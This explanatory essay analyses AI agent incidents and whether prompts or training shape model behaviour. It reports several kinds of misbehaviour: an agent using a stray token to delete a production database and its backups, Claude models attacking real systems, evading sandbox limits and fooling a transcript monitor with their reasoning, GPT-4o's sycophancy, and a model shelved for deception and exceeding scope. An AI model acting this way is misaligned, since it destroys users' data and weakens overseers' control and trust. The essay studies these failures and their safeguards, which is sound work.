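The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Most of this account comes from a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, the day before Crane's post. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company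 Railway. It needed an access token to do this, which is a password for programs, unrelated to the tokens a model reads and writes. It found one in a file unconnected to the task and sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the production database, which held the customers' live data, was gone, along with its backups.

On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the missing data. Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once his team was in contact with Crane.

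### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent quoted one of its instructions, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It quoted a second rule and added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent's written admission of which safety rules it ignored.

The reply, like the confession of Summer Yue's email agent, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A different model, given the same transcript, could probably have written much the same confession even though it hadn't taken the actions.

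Read literally, the second rule the agent confessed to breaking also doesn't cover what it did. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command.

Anthropic made a similar mistake about its models that summer. In July it reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during tests because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". One of the models, questioned later, admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. A better method, which Crane's post does not report using, was to rerun the model from a point in the transcript with different evidence in its context and see whether its actions changed.

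### What would have stopped the deletion

A rule that named cloud storage, such as "never delete anything on Railway", might have helped. It is easier to apply than "never guess", which works only if the model recognises that it is guessing. But even a well-worded rule can fail, and it can drop out of the context, as Yue's did during compaction.

Better judgement would have helped too, since nobody had asked for a deletion and the agent could have reported the mismatch and waited. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) argues that "A human hesitates before a bad command", while an agent calls the next tool. But people don't always hesitate long enough. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) described in *Postgres volume lost* how they had tried to fix a conflict between two volumes and used the same API call to delete the one with the production data.

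Cursor could have stopped the command before it ran. Cursor's *Terminal* describes the three approval modes that existed before Cursor changed them in May 2026. In the default mode, commands ran without approval in a sandbox that blocked network traffic except to a list of common developer sites, which does not include Railway. In another mode the user had to approve every command, and in the third the agent ran everything without asking.

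Crane's post doesn't say which mode PocketOS used. The request reached Railway, so either the command ran outside the sandbox, someone had widened the sandbox's network access, or the sandbox failed. A person may have approved the command without reading it closely or permitted such commands in advance. Cursor's controls have also failed outright. In *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), a user reported that an agent deleted files and killed unrelated processes, mostly while in a mode that was supposed to let it only read and plan.

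Two of Cursor's other protections would not have covered this case. One stopped the agent from deleting files automatically, but the agent deleted a volume on another company's servers through a web request. The other, the sandbox, restricted where an agent could write but let it read the whole disk, so it would not have hidden the access token. Cursor's *Run Modes* records that in October 2026 the company added an optional setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project folder. This setting would have helped PocketOS only if the file with the token was outside that folder.

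Crane and Railway disagree most about the token. PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. Crane says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. He also says Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project and environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

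Railway did offer narrower tokens, as it says, but they might not have prevented the deletion. Custom domains normally belong to the live service, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to production. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and nothing else, but of the kinds of access Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps restricts what the holder may do as well as where they may do it.

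The two companies also describe the agent's access differently. Cooper said that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. When critics made the same point, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. The distinction made no difference to the database, because an agent's access rights include every credential it can read, even those nobody meant it to use.

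Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Crane wanted something like typing the volume's name, but programmers on Hacker News pointed out that an agent can type a name too. If the API had required a second request, the agent might have sent that as well. A warning that the volume held production data could still have made the agent reconsider, but only a confirmation from outside the agent, such as a code sent to a person's phone, would have blocked the deletion regardless of what the agent decided. Crane's list of demands includes a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

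Backups out of the agent's reach would have limited the damage. Crane says Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery supports the claim that a copy survived. But the customer could not confirm that it existed, and neither could the support staff for more than 30 hours, so it did not help the rental firms on Saturday.

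### Asking and preventing

Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, draws the same line, arguing that permissions, sandboxing and policy must be enforced as infrastructure. The difference is easy to write down. Let $H$ be the set of harmful actions and $L$ the set of actions that the agent's access rights and the surrounding checks allow. The chance of harm at a given step is then

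$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \sum_{a \,\in\, H \cap L} \Pr(a)$$

where $\Pr(a)$ is the probability that the agent attempts action $a$. Instructions and training make the terms of this sum smaller, while a limit removes terms from it.

Making the terms smaller may not be enough for an agent that runs all day. Suppose good instructions reduce the chance of a catastrophic deletion to one in 100,000 tasks. A company that runs 200 tasks a day runs 73,000 a year, so its chance of at least one deletion that year is $1 - 0.99999^{73{,}000}$, or about 52%. Most companies would accept those odds for sending an awkwardly worded email but not for losing their only database. Agents can also break rules that a company's employees follow. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when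 nobody is supposed to change the system.

Railway had a safeguard against this kind of loss, but it didn't apply to deletions made through the API. When a user deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data and emailed a link for cancelling the deletion. Railway's staff knew that the API skipped this delay, because one of them explained it in reply to antjanlaban's request for help. Immediate destruction was therefore inside $L$ for anyone with an API token, though not for someone using only the dashboard.

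After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to make the scope of each token clearer. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started, other customers asked for tokens with a narrower scope.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connector, which offers a fixed set of tools and doesn't require a token on the user's disk. He writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is true only if the agent has no other access to Railway. PocketOS's agent would still have found the old token and could have used it to call the API directly, so the company would also have had to revoke the token.

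### Four safeguards and their costs

Narrow credentials limit the damage from every kind of mistake, including ones nobody predicted. But they take time to create and replace, and they cause more tasks to fail halfway because the agent lacks a permission. These failures can lead an agent to look for other credentials, as in the PocketOS case, where the agent began looking for a token because a credential didn't work. A company that narrows its agent's credentials therefore also has to make sure the agent can't reach broader ones.

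Separate environments let an agent break things without affecting production. But the company has to pay for a second copy of its system, and some faults appear only with real data and traffic. The separation also has to be complete. In its reply to Crane, the agent wrote that it had not checked whether the volume was shared across environments. If staging and production did share one, the volume the team intended for staging also held production data.

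If a person must approve each action, they can block a harmful one before it runs, but this is slow. Checking 200 commands at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes. In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user who wanted stricter controls still rejected per-command approval because it is "not agentic at all". People who face hundreds of approval requests are also likely to stop reading them.

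Cursor has moved away from such prompts. In May 2026 it stopped offering new users the mode that required approval for every command, though they can get the same behaviour by leaving the list of permitted commands empty. The recommended default now uses a small language model to check whether commands that can't run in the sandbox look safe. This saves the user time, but the check now depends on another model's output. An earlier version of Cursor's *Run Modes* carried the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary". Asking a person only about irreversible actions would be a sensible compromise, provided that a fixed rule, such as a list of API calls, determines which actions those are.

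Users barely notice delayed deletion until they need it, and it suits agents because they work fast. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to intervene. But the hosting company has to store unwanted data for two more days, and the delay can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a deleted volume still on the list, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it.

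The delay also doesn't keep the business running. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway explains that the volume is frozen until someone uses the emailed link. Under today's rules, PocketOS would still have lost access to its database until an administrator read that email, though this could have taken minutes instead of a weekend. Many actions also have no equivalent of a delayed deletion. An agent that overwrites a booking has not deleted anything, so the delay would not apply, and a shop that held back refunds for two days would make honest customers wait too.

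### What access rights cannot decide

Access rights broad enough for useful work also allow harmful choices. Even with a £100 cap on refunds, the shop's agent can give £100 to a fraudster or refuse someone whose screen really did arrive cracked. A programmer's agent that has no access to the production database can still write a faulty update that empties the database when the company installs it. No permission system can distinguish the good refund from the bad one, because the agent makes the same request in both cases. Within $L$, the outcome depends on the model's judgement and the context it has.

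The best evidence on both sides of this argument comes from Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice target. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were connected to the internet by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

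At first Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its September assessment, it still faults the setup and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. But Anthropic now faults the models too, for acting recklessly and for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue.

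Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and that attacking it was therefore permitted, because the company was reachable over the network and its name matched that of the fictional target. When the researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

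Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Clearer evidence hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the researchers made the evidence unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped by itself after it identified the systems as real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access as part of the job, so a better sandbox would not have solved the problem, and how the model used that access depended on the model itself.

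Anthropic also gave eight of its models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their sandbox. The PocketOS agent was similarly stuck on a routine task, with a way around the problem that nobody had offered it. Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, tried to cross the boundary in 56% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic is cautious about how far its simulated results apply to real systems, but a difference this large is hard to explain without differences in the models' weights.

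The same assessment tested how well a second model works as a check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews each proposed action that no rule already permits and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The tests had run without this classifier, so Anthropic applied it to the transcripts afterwards and reran a small number of tests to see what each model would do after a block.

| Model | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block |
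|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, which were blocked again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Mostly stopped attacking the real target |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic thinks the 7% may be so low because the run looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything in the run as unreal. A refund cap or a missing permission limits the agent regardless of its reasoning.

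Anthropic concludes that secure infrastructure is one layer among several, and that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail. Good judgement can also make a model less useful, or at least appear to. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was legitimately blocked. It trained a second version without those exercises, and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made a model lazy, so Anthropic released the second version. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake, and no longer believes they caused much of the laziness.

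## GPT-4o and Kimi K3.1 Pro: behaviour changed by training

Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that its employees preferred, and later regretted how it had trained the model. OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025 with GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. Users who tried an update before release liked it, but it turned out to be so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI rolled out the new weights on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the earlier weights. ChatGPT therefore briefly ran the new weights with a corrective prompt, so the episode is a rough test of whether a prompt can undo the effects of training.

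According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

### How the reward changed

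The last stage of GPT-4o's training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored each answer. Some signals measured whether an answer was correct or safe, and others measured whether users liked it. The weights given to the signals determined which kind of answer training favoured when they conflicted.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account says the update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

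A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Let the total reward combine a main signal and a user-approval signal, with weight $w$ on approval:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With $w = 0.2$, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With $w = 0.4$, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If $w$ starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.2, testing each change separately will not reveal that the flattering answer wins when both are applied.

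OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a training run without the new signal. xAI could test its explanation of the Grok incident by deleting a line and replaying a thread, but the equivalent test for a reward signal requires training the model again without it.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured flattery. A small user trial also went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers users prefer, so flattery probably raised the model's score in this trial, as it had in training. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the trial users had liked it.

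### The overnight prompt and the return to the old weights

OpenAI says it changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". It gives no rate of flattery before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much the new prompt helped. OpenAI evidently didn't think the change was enough, because it started replacing the weights the next day. The replacement took about 24 hours, and OpenAI spent part of that time trying to avoid introducing new faults.

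A prompt would have had to correct many habits at once. An instruction not to give compliments might stop the model from praising a bad business plan, but the model could still agree with a user's angry account of a quarrel. With 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, even a small share of replies that still flattered users or sided with them too readily would have meant a lot of bad advice.

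OpenAI's decision to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o doesn't prove that a better prompt would have failed. The earlier version had already served the same users, so restoring it carried little risk, though doing so also removed whatever the update had improved. The choice would have been harder if every available version had the same fault.

### The goblins in GPT-5.5

A year later OpenAI did face that choice over a much less serious fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

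OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per reply in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI also found that the reward signal it had designed for Nerdy tended to score answers that mentioned creatures above answers to the same task that didn't, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined.

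The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in the context, but as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI thinks later training spread these words further because it reused some of the model's own answers as examples. Unlike editing one personality's prompt, training one personality can affect the others, because they all share the same weights.

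OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. Employees testing that model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes, names six creatures and then bans all others unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. xAI had used the same kind of stopgap when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views.

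OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin line, for users who want the goblins back. This implies that the habit is still in the weights and that the line only suppresses it. OpenAI doesn't report how often goblins appear with or without the line, but that hardly matters here because an occasional goblin does no harm.

### The same character by training and by prompt

OpenAI was reacting to faults and ran no controlled comparison. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models the same characters by different methods and tested how well the characters held under each. The eleven characters included a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and one that secretly gives harmful advice. The researchers described each character in a "constitution" of about ten sentences, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful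 banter".

The three methods were putting the character in the system prompt, activation steering, and training in two stages. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's activations, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did to make Llama more obedient.

In the first stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its context. The small model answered the same prompts without it. Training then taught the small model to prefer the larger model's answers, using a method called direct preference optimization, which minimises this quantity:

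$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{P_0(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y^{+}$ the answer in character and $y^{-}$ the ordinary one. $P_0$ is the model before training, $P_\theta$ is the model during training, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (0.1 in this study) sets how strongly the difference counts. The quantity falls when the answer in character gains probability relative to the ordinary one. Because $x$ doesn't contain the constitution, training has to change the weights so that the model answers in character without the constitution in its prompt.

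In the second stage, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on the results.

To test how well the models stayed in character, the researchers added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts. A separate program then predicted which of the eleven characters had written each answer. Models given a character only in the system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models stayed in character most reliably on average.

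This test favours training, though. A model that follows a system prompt to be sarcastic is playing a role, so it is reasonable for it to stop when a user tells it to. For the trained model, sarcasm is the default, and the instruction to be natural gives it no reason to change. The researchers didn't ask a trained sarcastic model to be kind, which would have been closer to what OpenAI attempted with GPT-4o. Their result shows that training sets how a model behaves when the context doesn't specify otherwise, but not how easily an explicit prompt can override that behaviour.

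In a further test, the original model wrote the first answer in a short conversation, out of character, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more". The table shows how accurately the program recognised the character in the second answer, as an F1 score where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often a judge model found the trained model's answers more coherent than the prompted model's, in the separate set of 500 prompts.

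| Model | Recognised after first stage | Recognised after both stages | Judged more coherent than prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% |

A single out-of-character answer in the context sometimes moved the less trained models back towards their old behaviour. This was much rarer after the second stage. But the conversation had only two turns and the test included no prompted model, so it is weak evidence of how training and prompting compare over hours of work. Chen's compaction experiment is more informative about agents. In that experiment, norms from training mostly survived, but written company rules often didn't.

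The coherence figures are also somewhat uncertain. GLM 4.5 Air was the judge, and the trained models had learned to imitate its answers, so it may have given higher scores to answers in a style like its own. For Gemma, the margin over prompting is small enough to be due to chance.

Training made the outcome more predictable across models. The researchers offered each model pairs of traits from a list of about 150 and ranked the traits by which ones it tended to choose. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. Prompts, by contrast, can affect models very differently, as with the security warning that helped Grok 4.20 a great deal and Qwen 3 not at all.

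### Side effects, time and cost

Maiya and colleagues conclude that their training left general ability almost unchanged, except for the character that gives harmful advice, but their results for Qwen don't quite fit this conclusion. The table shows Qwen's percentage scores on TruthfulQA, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and MMLU (general knowledge).

| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
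|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7 | 59.5 | 74.1 |
| "Flourishing" character | 47.9 | 70.2 | 74.2 |
| Loving character | 47.4 | 70.0 | 74.4 |
| Harmful character | 35.6 | 67.2 | 73.5 |

The flourishing character is supposed to tell hard truths, yet its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell by 6.8 points. Its score on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, rose by 10.7. The standard errors were about 1.2 to 1.4 points, so neither change looks like noise. All three characters gained on WinoGrande, probably because of something their training runs had in common. TruthfulQA here compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the drop may not carry over to what the model would write. Nobody intended either change, and the researchers could find them only because they happened to run those tests.

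Unwanted behaviour is harder to trace in a model's weights than in a prompt, because an engineer can't read the weights and delete the line responsible. OpenAI noticed a habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025 but found the cause only after GPT-5.4, several months later, by comparing large numbers of training outputs. By then the habit had spread to another model.

Changing the weights of a leading model is also slow. OpenAI describes a ChatGPT update as many separate adjustments that it tests, combines, trains into one model and evaluates again. It released five major updates in the year after GPT-4o's launch, but changed the prompt in one night. Adjusting a small model takes far fewer resources. Maiya's team trained only a small set of added numbers for each character and merged them into the model.

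### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company that runs its own model can change the prompt as a quick fix and also retrain the model, which takes longer. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so for people who download them, it has to get the training right before release.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, most notably reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot found the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

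It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Kimi K3's score as 33.3%.

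This comparison isolates the effect of training better than the GPT-4o episode, because Moonshot measured the model with and without the change. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal lowered it by only 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. Most of the skill must have come from elsewhere, probably from programming itself. Finding the mistake behind a crash is much of the work of exploiting it, and Moonshot couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at its main task.

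More attempts could also offset part of the reduction. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a score of 81% in three attempts would rise to about 94% in five. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the model may never solve some of them, so the actual gain would be smaller.

Outside tests confirm that the released model is still very capable at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, and neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so although Moonshot had made the model somewhat less able to hack, it evidently had not made it refuse to. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each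 successful attack cost about $42.

This may still count as a success by Moonshot's own standard. The company wants to avoid releasing open weights that push the absolute limit of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The institute's results are compatible with that claim. It found that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the hacking ability available to anyone with the hardware has increased.

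### What the developer of a downloadable model can control

Whoever runs a downloaded model writes the system prompt, sets the temperature, builds the harness and decides what the agent may access. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives instructions for starting the model in several common programs. Moonshot can recommend a system prompt, but users don't have to use it. Further training can also change the weights, so even the weights are not a strict limit.

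Users' choices can greatly affect how a model behaves. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour differed several-fold between two configurations of the same weights. Some of the refusals the group measured came from the hosting company's filters, not the model, and someone running the model at home would not have those filters.

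Moonshot also can't repeat what OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because it can replace the model in its own app overnight but can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the Kimi K3 licence set conditions for some large commercial users. Courts can enforce such conditions, but the licence has no effect on what the model outputs.

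Limiting a capability through the weights also affects legitimate users. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and can block dangerous requests, so it can give a security team more help than a stranger. Moonshot published the same weights for everyone. It argues that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review, but removing security material presumably made K3.1 Pro worse at that too.

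### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI controls the prompt and harness for ChatGPT, so it could have tried to correct a badly behaved model there, but in September 2026 it cancelled a release instead. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous one at staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users.

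OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with a known quirk and a line in the Codex prompt to suppress it. It didn't do the same with Astra, which suggests it had little confidence that a prompt could fix deception. One reason may be that users can remove such a line from Codex, as the goblin command shows. Another may be that a prompt that works 99% of the time is good enough to suppress the goblin quirk, but not to stop an agent from misreporting what it did to a customer's files.

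We shouldn't infer much more than this, because OpenAI hasn't said whether it tried a prompt or a stricter harness on Astra, or how well either worked. It knew from its own tests after the Hugging Face breach that the harness and system prompt can have large effects. It was also under heavy scrutiny after that breach and had an older model that did better on both tests. A company in that position might hold back a model that a prompt could have fixed, because it couldn't show in time that the prompt worked.

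The two faults also differ in how much the rest of the agent could have compensated for them. Narrow access rights can limit the harm done by a model that exceeds its task, but they can't make its report truthful. A harness that keeps its own log of every action would let the user check the report.
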